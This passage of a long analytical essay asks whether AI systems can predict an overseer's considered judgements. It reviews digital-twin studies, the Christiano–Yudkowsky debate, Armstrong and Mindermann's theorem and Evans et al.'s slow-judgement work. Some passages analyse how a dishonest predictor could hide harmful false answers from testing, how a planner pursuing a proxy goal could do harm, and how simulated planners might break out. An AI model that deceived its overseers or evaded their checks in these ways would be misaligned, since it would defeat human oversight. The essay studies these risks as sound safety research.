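The most likely explanation is that Park's records were more relevant to the questions. The survey answers came from the same survey as the withheld questions, and Park and colleagues found that a person's other answers stated or implied 55% of the answers the model had to predict. Twins in the 19 new studies had to predict opinions about luxury goods or online advertising from personality tests and economic puzzles. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single dataset. On ten questions about which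 policies people supported, the question-specific differences the twins captured accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people. On the other 29 questions, they accounted for 0.4%, even though people's differences on those questions were almost as stable.

This doesn't show whether the records lack the necessary information or the models fail to use it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* provides some evidence for the second explanation. It describes a system that learns which of a person's past answers are relevant to which questions and gives the model only those answers. The share of exact matches rose from 57% to 62% in one wave and from 56% to 63% in the other.

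Fine-tuning helps mainly when other people have already answered the same question. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on the records and answers of other participants. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. But Ahn and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 170 social science studies accounted for 7.6% of the differences between people in those studies and only 0.7% in 40 new ones, compared with 1.8% in the new ones for a model without that training. Two models fine-tuned on answers from the 500-question dataset became worse at predicting question-specific differences. Accuracy for an overseer who faces new questions would therefore probably be lower than 75.2%.

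### Whose answers models predict worst

A predictor that works well on average may still fail for particular kinds of overseer. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

In Park's study, the models were least accurate at predicting the GSS answers of people who hadn't finished high school and people with household incomes below $10,000. When Claude had interviews and survey answers rather than only demographics, the gap in its accuracy between the best and worst predicted education levels fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. The gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6 points, and the gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2. Participants' own consistency varied between groups by about as much, and the worst predicted groups also changed their answers most.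 Only 2.3% of the sample, or about 24 people, hadn't finished high school, so the results for them are rough.

Political moderates' answers were among the easiest to predict in Peng's study and the hardest to predict from interviews in Park's. This may be because Peng's study measured how close predictions were to people's answers, while Park's counted exact matches. Moderates probably choose more answers near the middle of a scale, so a model that also stays near the middle will score well on closeness but not necessarily on exact matches. Knowing that someone is a moderate also reveals much less about her answers to political questions than knowing that she is very liberal or very conservative.

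Membership in these groups explains little of why some people are easier to predict than others. In Park's study, when the model was given interviews and survey answers, political ideology accounted for 8% of the variation in accuracy between participants, income for 3%, education for 1% and gender for almost none. Some of the remaining variation is chance, but much of it probably depends on how unusual a person's opinions are. Ahn and colleagues found that the model's predictions stayed near the average even for people whose answers were far from it. A well-educated overseer with eccentric views could therefore be harder to predict than a typical member of a badly predicted group.

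These studies also can't show how accurate the predictions would be for people outside the United States. Nearly all the participants were Americans who had agreed to answer hundreds of questions.

### Which standards the models reach

None of these studies had a spouse or friend predict the same answers, so they don't directly test the acquaintance standard. A rough comparison is possible for personality. Claude's correlation of 0.56 from interviews matches the one Youyou and colleagues got from Facebook Likes, and is a little higher than the 0.49 for Facebook friends. The people and questionnaires were different, but a model given a two-hour interview may predict someone's traits about as well as a friend does. The same is plausible for opinions on familiar political and social questions, since people aren't very good at predicting each other's opinions either. It is more doubtful for new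 subjects, where the twins' predictions hardly distinguished one person from another.

The models predict participants' answers less accurately than participants reproduce them when asked again. On the GSS, Claude's best result was 72.8% and the fine-tuned model's was 75.2%, compared with 79.5% for the participants themselves. Park and colleagues report a normalised score of 1.00 for personality, but the raw correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the participants' second attempt, a ratio of about 0.9. The researchers presumably calculated this ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios, in which case a few inconsistent participants could raise the average considerably.

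The coverage standard is much further away. Even Claude with the fullest records got 27% of the GSS answers wrong, and no study separately measured accuracy on questions where a wrong prediction would do grave harm. Claude's calibration is more encouraging for deferral. When Park and colleagues asked it how likely a person was to give each answer, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Couples were badly overconfident about each other. But good calibration on ordinary survey questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on rare and dangerous ones. Claude was also just as well calibrated when it knew only a person's demographics, so good calibration doesn't require much knowledge of the person.

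All of these results are for quick answers. Half of Park's participants finished more than 220 survey questions and several other tasks within 55 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per question. The people who provided the 500-question records spent about 17 seconds on each question. Some of the models' errors might therefore be correct predictions of considered judgements. One task in Zhang and Ma's study asks people to estimate how many African countries there are after seeing a misleading number. People's guesses drift towards that number, but most of the twins ignored it and gave the correct answer, 54. That answer is a good prediction of what the same people would say after looking it up, even though it is a bad prediction of their quick guesses. It is less clear that everyone who refused the vaccine would accept it after an afternoon's thought.

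## Where past answers do not settle the next one

The models in the last section made poor use of their records, so better models will probably predict people more accurately. But even a predictor that made perfect use of its evidence would sometimes be wrong, because two overseers can give the same answers for years and then disagree about something new. This is the main reason to think the coverage standard is beyond human ability, and the standard may also be beyond any machine that has only people's words and behaviour to go on.

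### Ten barrels

In the genie debate, Christiano also made a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky mostly accepted. He argued that if the overseer behaves sensibly, a system that follows predicted orders will fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have failed too, or if the system makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong". This sounds reassuring, since one would expect a capable system to avoid obvious mistakes.

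Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about a human, an AI and ten barrels that only the human can look inside. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts that the human will say "red" again, but the tenth barrel holds white balls. The human calls the AI a fool, because red is nothing like white.

The AI reasoned well, even though the human sees its answer as a gross error. Suppose every barrel holds only red or only white balls, and the AI started with no idea how common each colour was. It can then use the formula from the purchasing example, with one imaginary red barrel and one imaginary white one. After nine red barrels, the probability that the tenth is red is (1 + 9) / (2 + 9), or 91%. A far more intelligent system with the same evidence would also have said "red".

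The barrels stand for what Yudkowsky calls "reflectively stable or 'philosophical' degrees of freedom". These are questions a person could answer either way without contradicting her other views, and she would keep her answer after thinking it over. Examples are how much the suffering of fish counts against cheaper food, and whether to refuse a blackmailer even when paying would cost less. An overseer can approve thousands of ordinary purchases without revealing her view on either.

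Yudkowsky adds that these parts of a person's outlook are "not fully correlated". If they were fully correlated, the first nine barrels would determine the tenth. If they were completely independent, the first nine would be no evidence about the tenth, and even 91% would be too confident. Real people are somewhere in between, though perhaps closer to independence than one might hope. Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable differences between people in the survey data they analysed were specific to a single question.

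### Reasonable predictions and accurate ones

Yudkowsky was willing to agree that an AI that works well with human involvement could also work with very little of it, given good enough predictions. But the predictions had to be "really actually accurate", not just reasonable given the data so far.

A predictor is perfectly calibrated if it is 91% sure in many situations like the tenth barrel and right in ten out of eleven of them. But when it faces ten such questions, all serious and independent of each other, it has only a 39% chance of getting every one right, which is a failure under the coverage standard.

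A predictor that estimates a 9% chance of being wrong can consult the overseer, and Yudkowsky thought cases like the tenth barrel were the reason to keep humans in the loop. But the predictor must first detect that the question depends on something the overseer has never revealed. Suppose a plan involves buying a farm that keeps ten million fish in painful conditions. If the predictor treats this as an ordinary purchase, it may assign a 99% probability to her approval and never consult her.

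Yudkowsky also worried about predictions that are reasonable one at a time and disastrous together. If the overseer has a 1% chance of raising an important objection in each round of orders, a predictor that always gives her most likely answer will leave the objection out every time and still be right in 99% of rounds. If the rounds are independent, the real overseer would have a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 rounds, and would almost certainly raise it within 1,000.

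Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that someone who has kept quiet for 99 rounds becomes very likely to speak up in the hundredth, so leaving out the objection would by then be a plain error. He thought a system that only partly understands people could still make this error. There may also be no last round, just a slow decline over a million simulated ones. But this problem is easier than the barrels because the predictor already has the information it needs. It could include the objection in 1% of its predicted answers, or track how the risk builds up.

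### Examining the overseer's brain

Yudkowsky suggested that total coverage, including getting the tenth barrel right, might be possible with a "molecular-nanotech level examination of a programmer's brain plus some amount of mindcrime". The programmer here is the overseer, and molecular nanotechnology means hypothetical machines that work on single molecules.

The examination is a way of looking directly at what produces the overseer's answers. If she would object to the fish farm, the cause is presumably already in her brain, even if nothing she has said or done reveals it.

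To get her answer from a scan, the system would still have to work out what her brain would do during three hours of reading and thinking, and the most direct way is to simulate it. A detailed enough simulation might be conscious. *Mindcrime* means wronging a simulated mind, for example by creating it to answer one distressing question and then deleting it. A system that predicts millions of answers this way might commit mindcrime millions of times.

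Yudkowsky said that such an examination might be enough, not that anything less would fail. A few frank conversations might reveal a lot of what an overseer's purchasing decisions don't. His remark still indicates how much he thought ordinary observation could miss.

### Imitating a person exactly

Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, gives a separate argument that the task needs more than human intelligence: imitating someone exactly is harder than surpassing them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose play no scholar could distinguish from that of Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than to build one that could beat him. Similarly, people are much more intelligent than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because they would need all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own.

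By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for human in a thorough enough test would probably have to be more intelligent than anyone on Earth. To imitate a person perfectly, it would need the ability to learn models as complex as a whole human brain, and Yudkowsky couldn't see how a system with that ability would be anything less than a superintelligence. So builders who wanted safe AI through exact imitation would first need a superintelligence they could trust.

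In his comments on the essay, Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation. He wanted a design in which imitations could make many mistakes without becoming dangerous (a later section covers whether that is realistic).

Yudkowsky's argument applies only partly to a predictor of considered judgements. The predictor only has to predict what the overseer would conclude, not write like her or share her sense of humour, and for most plans a crude model of her is enough. On hard questions, however, her conclusion may depend on a long chain of expert reasoning, which the predictor must be able to follow or replace with something equally good. To do that for any overseer, it would have to keep up with surgeons on surgery and bridge engineers on bridges, which no single person can do. In that respect the coverage standard requires superhuman ability, and a sufficiently intelligent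 machine could have it.

Two styles of play could both fit every game that Shuusaku left behind and still differ in a position he never faced, and even the skill of the strongest Go program wouldn't show which style was his.

### Wants and mistakes

A predictor that knew the overseer's values could derive her answers to questions unlike any she has answered. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a predictor can't learn those values from her behaviour alone, because people make mistakes.

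They describe a person in three parts. Her *reward function*, R, gives a score to each thing she might do in each situation, according to how much she wants it. Her *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of her biases and errors. Her *policy*, π, is what she actually does in every situation. So

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. According to the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that produces π from R, so any behaviour is compatible with any wants. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

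Suppose an overseer approves every plan that will finish on time and rejects every plan that will finish late. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Punctual plans | She picks what she wants |
| Late plans | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She approves punctual plans out of habit |

More answers wouldn't help, since all three explanations lead to the same answer to every question. Most people would dismiss the last two as silly. Scientists often dismiss such explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor.

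Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work here. The explanation in which the overseer wants late plans is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses her wants and her way of choosing. The explanation from habit is about as simple as any can be, since it contains little more than a description of what she does.

For a real person, a sensible explanation needs a great deal more. It must specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The researchers mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. (That sensible explanations are always more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and don't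 prove.)

An AI that acted on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could do a lot of harm. Whatever the AI did, there would be some set of wants that fits the behaviour and under which the AI's loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a want or a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that builders could give a machine a few and let it infer the rest from data.

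One of their examples supports Yudkowsky's remark about the brain. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he *can* beat her.

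Alice's call is the same either way. But if she were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the reader knows what each part of the program represents. That would be much harder to find out for a brain.

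### Testing predictions instead

The theorem is a serious problem for the approach Christiano describes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, in which a system observes a user, infers the user's preferences and tries to satisfy them. Nobody can check the inference, because there is no list of the user's true preferences to compare it with.

The theorem is much less of a problem for a system that only predicts what people will say. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person does, so they don't show that her answers are unpredictable. If "considered judgement" means whatever the overseer writes after three hours at her desk, it is behaviour too.

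Christiano can therefore reply that short-term predictions can be tested. Builders can compare the overseer's real answers in the counterfactual loop with the predicted ones. If the predictor started with somewhat wrong assumptions about people, its errors would reveal this and it could learn from them. This doesn't require a theory of human error. If the overseer is stricter when she is hungry, the predictor has to learn that pattern, but it doesn't have to learn whether her strictness is a mistake.

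This is a good reply to the theorem, but it works less well for the barrels, because random tests rarely include the question that matters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one prediction in a million is wrong, builders would need about three million random tests with no errors. An overseer who spent three hours on each answer would need 4,500 working years. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of accuracy on new types of question, such as those that a new technology raises.

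Detecting a predictor that is wrong on purpose could take even more human work. In his essay on Christiano's proposal, Yudkowsky imagines a dishonest superintelligence that needs to give only a millionth of its total probability to harmful false answers. The probability it gives each real answer is then about one part in a million lower than an honest predictor's, which is almost no evidence against it. After a million real answers, the odds that it is honest fall to about 37% of what they were. Reducing them to a thousandth takes about seven million answers. In this scenario each answer takes a person a full day, so that would require about 28,000 working years. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of answers for each bad predictor. He called this a tricky mathematical problem and didn't present a solution.

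A system may have to predict judgements that nobody will ever check. Suppose an overseer has answered 500 questions, each after three hours of thought, and has always followed a standard rule of her profession. One predictor models her as agreeing with the rule, and another models her as following it out of a habit that she would abandon after a month of thought. Both make the same predictions about what she will say after three hours, and every test confirms them. If the system acts on what she would say after a month, the two predictors could lead it to take opposite actions.

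Builders could give the overseer a month to consider a few of the questions, but not a thousand years. When nobody can check a judgement, the choice between the predictors depends on assumptions about which of her habits are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, and testing cannot get around it for these judgements.

### What more intelligence would change

A more intelligent predictor would make better use of the same evidence. It could follow an expert overseer's reasoning and think of explanations for her answers that a weaker system would miss. It could then look for questions on which those explanations imply different answers and ask her about them, instead of waiting for the coin to pick them. It would also be more likely to notice that the fish farm isn't just another purchase.

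However, the predictor could infer only so much, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer's answers to serious questions depend on 1,000 independent features of her outlook, each with two equally likely values. The predictor then needs 1,000 bits of information about her, and 100 answers give it at most 100.

Information about people in general would help a lot. If 95% of people are on the same side of each issue, a predictor with this information needs only about 286 bits, since most overseers will be typical on most issues. But that is still more than 100. If the predictor treated the overseer as typical on every issue, it would be wrong about roughly 50 of the 1,000 features.

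Reasoning alone cannot supply the missing information. It has to come from the overseer, through more answers, long conversations, observation of her daily life or a scan of her brain. A superintelligence might help to collect it, since it could ask better questions and perhaps invent a way to scan her brain.

The coverage standard is probably beyond human ability, but calling it "superhuman" is slightly misleading, because it requires knowing facts about the overseer that she has never revealed as well as having more skill than any one person has.

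If the overseer's answer to a question will depend on what she happens to read first, even the best possible predictor could only estimate the odds of each answer, however much intelligence or data it had.

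## Predicting the result of long deliberation

An overseer who thinks about a question for hours or weeks will read documents, do calculations and come across objections she hadn't expected. To predict her answer, the system must anticipate which considerations she will find and how much weight she will give them.

Suppose the overseer has to approve or reject a new supplier, and an old inspection report describes a serious accident at its factory. She has a 10% chance of approving if she finds the report and a 90% chance if she doesn't. With three hours to deliberate, she has a 60% chance of finding it, so the overall chance of approval is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90%, or 42%. With two weeks, she has a 95% chance of finding it, and the chance of approval falls to 14%. A predictor that models her attitude to safety perfectly but has no information about the report would predict a 90% chance in both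 cases.

In this example, the longer period makes her answer easier to predict because she will almost certainly find the report. A predictor that finds the same facts doesn't need to know how she will search for them. But two weeks also give her time to question her priorities and talk to people who disagree with her, and the predictor can't look up what she will conclude from this.

Longer deliberation also leaves fewer examples to learn from. In a working year of 2,000 hours, an overseer could answer about 670 questions if each took three hours, but only 25 if each took two weeks.

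### Quick answers as evidence about slow ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) ran what seems to be the first direct test of such predictions, reported in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Because slow judgements were scarce, they hoped that an algorithm could learn from many quick answers and a few slow ones. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with a team in Oxford, suggests on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that one slow judgement could take five hours, enough time for a person to give 600 answers of 30 seconds each.

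In a 2017 talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans illustrated this with an imaginary person, Alice. After 20 seconds, she assigns a probability of 0% to the claim that Barack Obama will enforce sharia law, and long research doesn't change her answer. For the claim that Marco Rubio skipped 18 defence votes, she starts at 50% and ends at 100%. A predictor that can learn which questions are like the one about sharia law can rely on quick answers to them and needs few slow ones.

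The researchers designed three tasks:

- **Fermi estimation.** People judged how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, for instance that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could calculate but not look anything up.
- **Fact-checking.** People judged how likely it was that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web. The website PolitiFact had already published a verdict on each statement.
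- **Paper evaluation.** Researchers judged how useful a paper on machine learning was for their own research.

Paper evaluation is the task closest to an overseer's, because the right prediction depends on the person as well as the paper. As Ought points out, one reader may want detailed proofs and another an explanation in words. Too few volunteers took part, so the study has no results for paper evaluation.

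For the other two tasks, each person answered a question three times in one sitting. On an estimation question, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For fact-checking, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The "slow" answers therefore took at most about four minutes for estimation and eight for fact-checking, and people could stop early. Volunteers recruited through social media gave about 26,500 answers, but half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer.

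### Scores against baselines

The algorithms had to predict slow answers that the researchers had withheld. In the easiest version, they could learn from all the remaining slow answers. In harder versions, the researchers left them only 10% or 3% of these, to imitate a project that had to rely mainly on quick answers.

Most of the algorithms relied on collaborative filtering, which film services use to predict someone's ratings from those of similar people. Nearest neighbours uses the people whose answers were most similar to the person's own. Matrix factorisation describes each person and each question with a few numbers. Two neural networks learned such numbers and predicted the quick, medium and slow answers together, one of them on the assumption that answers change linearly over time. A hierarchical regression instead left out who was answering and estimated how everyone's answers to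 a question changed with time.

The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 3% of them | Fact-checking, all slow answers | Fact-checking, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
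| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, straight line | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The truth, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

An error of 0.138 corresponds to a typical miss of 37 percentage points, and 0.098 to one of 31 points. On estimation, the best algorithm was therefore clearly better than always saying 50%, but on fact-checking it was only slightly better. Hiding 97% of the slow answers made little difference to the best scores. That is encouraging for the use of quick answers, though it may only mean that the slow answers weren't very different from the quick ones.

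The last two rows of the table are predictions from someone who already knows which statements are true. Predicting 100% for true statements and 0% for false ones does much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are rarely certain. If a person gives a true statement 60%, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16 and a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01. Predicting the average answer people give to true statements or to false ones, whichever applies, works far better. This beat every algorithm on fact-checking, so a model that could check facts well would have helped there. On estimation, the regression beat it when all the slow answers were available, presumably because some questions mislead nearly everyone.

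Disappointingly, the algorithm that did best on estimation, and on most of the other tests, had no information about the individual. The study therefore doesn't show that a system can learn how a particular person's views will develop.

The study also didn't test very thoroughly how well a person's quick answers predict her slow ones. To keep the test separate from the training data, the researchers always hid the person's medium answer to the same question, and hid her quick answer 80% of the time. They didn't report the score for using the quick answer itself as the prediction of the slow one. That comparison would have been useful because an overseer's predictor could ask her for a first reaction and use it to predict what she would conclude later.

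### Why the data was limiting

Evans and colleagues were frank that their dataset was a poor test. They gave three main reasons.

One problem was that quick and slow answers were too similar. Slow answers were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommended tasks that need more research and in which a little extra work always improves the answer slightly.

Another problem was that they could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. They couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally skilled, so an algorithm had little to learn about any individual. More answers from each person would help. Questions without a correct answer would also help, because differences in people's values barely affect their answers when everyone is trying to find the same truth.

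The algorithms also couldn't make much use of the questions themselves, because fewer than 2,500 questions per task weren't enough for the language models of 2018 to learn which were hard. This limitation probably no longer applies, since current language models can do many of the calculations and check many of the claims. The lack of differences between people would still be a problem, however good the model was.

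An earlier pilot gave paid participants slightly more time, up to 320 seconds for estimation and 540 for fact-checking, spread over four answers. Evans reports that accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest on estimation, and from 56% to 65% on fact-checking. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% on estimation and 52% on fact-checking. For the same total amount of human work, the algorithms learned more from a mixture with many slower answers than from mostly quick ones.

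In the pilot, people's confidence often grew faster than their accuracy. On fact-checking, their squared error tended to rise with more time, because they moved their estimates towards 0% or 100% without enough reason.

Answers showed some sign of settling. On fact-checking, 12% of answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth, although the fourth was the longest. The figures for estimation were 13%, 13% and 6%. But most people stopped well before time ran out, so some answers may have stayed the same only because people had stopped thinking about them. The pilot also can't show whether people would reach the same conclusion if they started again a month later.

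### Opinions after discussion

Deliberative polls give people much longer to think, and ask about issues on which people's values differ. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls, in which a representative group answers a survey, receives information, discusses the issues and then answers again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the group's average opinion often changes substantially, and people can become less polarised on complicated policy questions.

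*Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines three large polls and finds that support voiced in the discussions strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified it well. Opinions did not all change in the same direction, and in one poll disagreement grew on 9% of the questions. So to predict a participant's final opinion, a system would also need to forecast other people's arguments. An overseer who works alone is easier to predict in this respect than one who consults advisers.

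Some of the apparent change is probably noise. People with extreme opinions tended to move back towards the average after deliberating, but this also happened, to a somewhat lesser extent, in comparison groups that did not deliberate.

A language model might be able to simulate the discussion and predict people's final positions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried this with six recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Simulated Koreans with different backgrounds discussed policy in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers asked each of them privately for their position before the discussion and after each round.

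The discussions looked realistic. The agents replied to each other and gave reasons on both sides, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position. However, in five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion when each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, so most of the change didn't depend on what the others had argued. On six of the seven questions in this part of the test, groups that started in full agreement and groups that started evenly split also finished close together, on the side that most of the simulated people had chosen in the survey before any discussion.

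A one-line reminder of their starting position made agents change their positions far less. This is a bad sign for a predictor that simulates the overseer, because a detail of the prompt can determine whether the simulated overseer is persuaded.

The team then built agents from the records of 498 people who had answered the opening survey of a 2017 deliberative poll about two South Korean nuclear reactors. The agents matched neither the real group's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. These results are for groups, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so they don't rule out better predictions of individuals. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to collect arguments instead. A predictor of an overseer's judgements could use those arguments to list considerations she might come across, but it would still have to work out which ones she would find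 convincing.

### Does more reasoning help the model?

Many current language models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this helps them predict a person's conclusions.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years. Three openly available models predicted answers to 183 withheld questions, with and without explicit reasoning. Reasoning made no difference to how close the predictions were to people's answers, but it improved the correlation across people. The highest closeness score was 78.8% and the highest correlation was 0.59, both with reasoning and the fullest records.

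That correlation is much higher than the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for twins in new studies, probably because the panel's questions are more closely related to each other. They cover topics such as jobs, families and household equipment.

In an earlier test, *Twin-2K-500* found that a version of the twins that reasoned before answering had a slightly lower closeness than the main version (70.4% compared with 71.7%).

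A model may reason well in a way that the person wouldn't. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compares people's explanations of their reactions to advertising with those given by their digital twins. The twins' ratings were more accurate when their reasoning resembled the person's, even after the researchers controlled for how much relevant information the interview contained. But the twins were usually more analytical. For advertising sent by post, their explanations scored 2.18 for analytical thinking, compared with 1.31 for people's. People tended to talk about what they saw or heard, while the twins more often brought up facts about the person from the interview. For example, a person might say she dislikes a leaflet because it is ugly, while her twin's explanation is that she is saving for a house.

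Training may contribute to this. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite research in which post-training, the stages after a model learns from a large body of text, made models match human behaviour less well.

People answered fairly quickly in these tests too, so the scores can't show whether extra reasoning brings a twin closer to a person's considered judgement or to the model's own conclusion.

### Predicting someone who plans

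There is also a theoretical argument that predicting long deliberation is dangerous. In an online discussion of Christiano's proposals, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor reconstructed it from conversations with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A system could predict what plan a person will make by simulating her physically, but that would take far too much computation. A more practical way is to work out what she is trying to achieve and then plan towards the same goal. Soares argued that nobody should trust such a system without understanding how its planning works, and that the theory of good planning still has unsolved problems.

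Another participant replied that this requirement is too strict, because people can predict most of each other's behaviour with rough models far simpler than a whole brain. A machine could learn such a model from data without its builders designing any ability to plan, just as it can learn to forecast the weather without a built-in ability to do so.

Taylor answered that long deliberation is different, because people continually decide what to think about next. If people solve a hard mathematical problem by breaking it into parts, a system that predicts their answer will probably have to break it up too. If the system chooses unhelpful parts, it will waste its effort or need an enormous amount of computing power. To predict their answer, it must be about as good as they are at deciding what to think about next. Taylor thought this was clear for two weeks of thought but much less clear for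 one minute, when a system might predict the result by recognising patterns.

The danger comes from combining skilful planning with a poor understanding of the person's aim. Suppose an overseer runs a hospital and wants fewer infections. In all the plans the predictor has learned from, fewer infections also meant fewer reported infections, so it wrongly treats the reported number as her goal. When predicting what she would propose after two weeks of thought, it may produce a detailed, workable plan for testing fewer patients. A weaker planner with the same error would probably produce a muddled plan that does less harm. Taylor accepted that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but was concerned about one that is accurate most of the time and occasionally plans for the wrong goal.

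In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice quotes a more speculative version of the worry, in which a predictor simulates planners in so much detail that they try to break out of the system.

### What remains in dispute

Taylor agreed that a model could learn to plan without anyone designing or understanding its planning, but she still doubted whether builders could make such a predictor safe without that understanding.

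The other participant thought that people may already understand planning well enough, and asked what was missing. Taylor gave the example of decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. If a system has to predict the conclusions of someone writing a paper on decision theory, it may get them wrong if its own planning depends on a mistaken theory. One reply was that a similar predictor with a better theory would make better predictions, so the system could switch to it once some examples distinguished the two. Another was that a wrong decision theory is a mild fault, and a design that can't cope with it certainly couldn't cope with a predictor that is actively hostile. Taylor said she wasn't completely convinced by the argument she was defending.

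Christiano agreed with most of this argument, including that good predictors of people would contain some goal-directed reasoning and that builders who obtained that reasoning by training might not understand it. But he didn't think researchers should therefore settle the theory of good decisions first. In his approach, a system can work with a mistaken theory for a while, as long as it defers to people and lets them correct it.

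Language models have since learned to choose their own lines of thought at length, largely through training rather than from an explicit theory of planning, so the participant who expected this to be learnable was right. But as Taylor feared, their builders still have a limited understanding of how these models plan.

The danger depends partly on what the predictor produces. If it writes a plan for the hospital, the plan could contain harmful details that nobody notices. It has much less scope to introduce such details if it only estimates that the overseer would rate someone else's plan at 0.8. That estimate can still be disastrously wrong if the predictor is wrong about her aim, and builders might not notice for a long time because they have only 25 two-week answers a year for comparison.

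### Christiano's proposed comparison

In his Arbital essay on the counterfactual loop, Christiano suggested a test that doesn't depend on how the predictor works. It compares a machine with a person who has to decide on the spot:

1. Someone makes a decision quickly or under pressure, and the builders record the situation as it was at the time.
2. The machine receives the same information and predicts what a person would conclude after deliberating at length.
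3. A person actually deliberates at length about the recorded situation.
4. The builders check whether the machine's prediction or the quick human judgement was closer to that conclusion.

Christiano thought that even a machine with a weak understanding of people might pass the test, and he argued that the objection to letting it decide would then become "substantially weaker". He gave autonomous weapons as an example. If a weapon passed, he thought its prediction of a human overseer's judgements would be a legitimate answer to the most common human-rights objections, but he feared that such weapons would make killing much cheaper and less risky for whoever used them.

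The result of comparing the machine with a human depends heavily on who the human is. To find out whether the machine should replace an overseer's snap decisions, the builders should compare it with the overseer's own hurried judgements. To test the acquaintance standard, they need a colleague or spouse who tries to predict her conclusion. Van Nostrand's experiment made the first kind of comparison, but with human forecasters instead of a machine. The forecasters predicted her conclusions better than her own three-minute estimates did. The person who deliberates should not have seen either prediction or know how the decision turned out, since both could influence her conclusion.

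The test would be slow but possible. Suppose the machine is right on 80% of decisions, the hurried human is right on 70%, and both are right on 60%. The builders would need around 230 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At three hours per decision, one person would need about 700 hours, or a little over four months of work. At two weeks per decision, it would take more than nine years.

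A machine could also do better in this comparison even if its mistakes were more harmful, and 230 ordinary decisions may not include any that could end in disaster.

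## When a weaker predictor is good enough

A few hundred test decisions can't show that a predictor will be right about the rare decisions that could end in disaster. Christiano didn't think it always had to be right. In the genie debate, he argued that most wrong predictions would do little harm, and that a system could avoid most of the very harmful ones with only a very weak model of people.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

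On Arbital, Christiano wrote that the only advantage of a genie, which asks people for its orders, seemed to be that it makes no errors in predicting those orders. He thought that asking added little safety and put the genie at an enormous disadvantage, because it has to wait for someone at every important decision. His pseudo-genie is the same machine, but it acts mostly on predictions of what people would answer.

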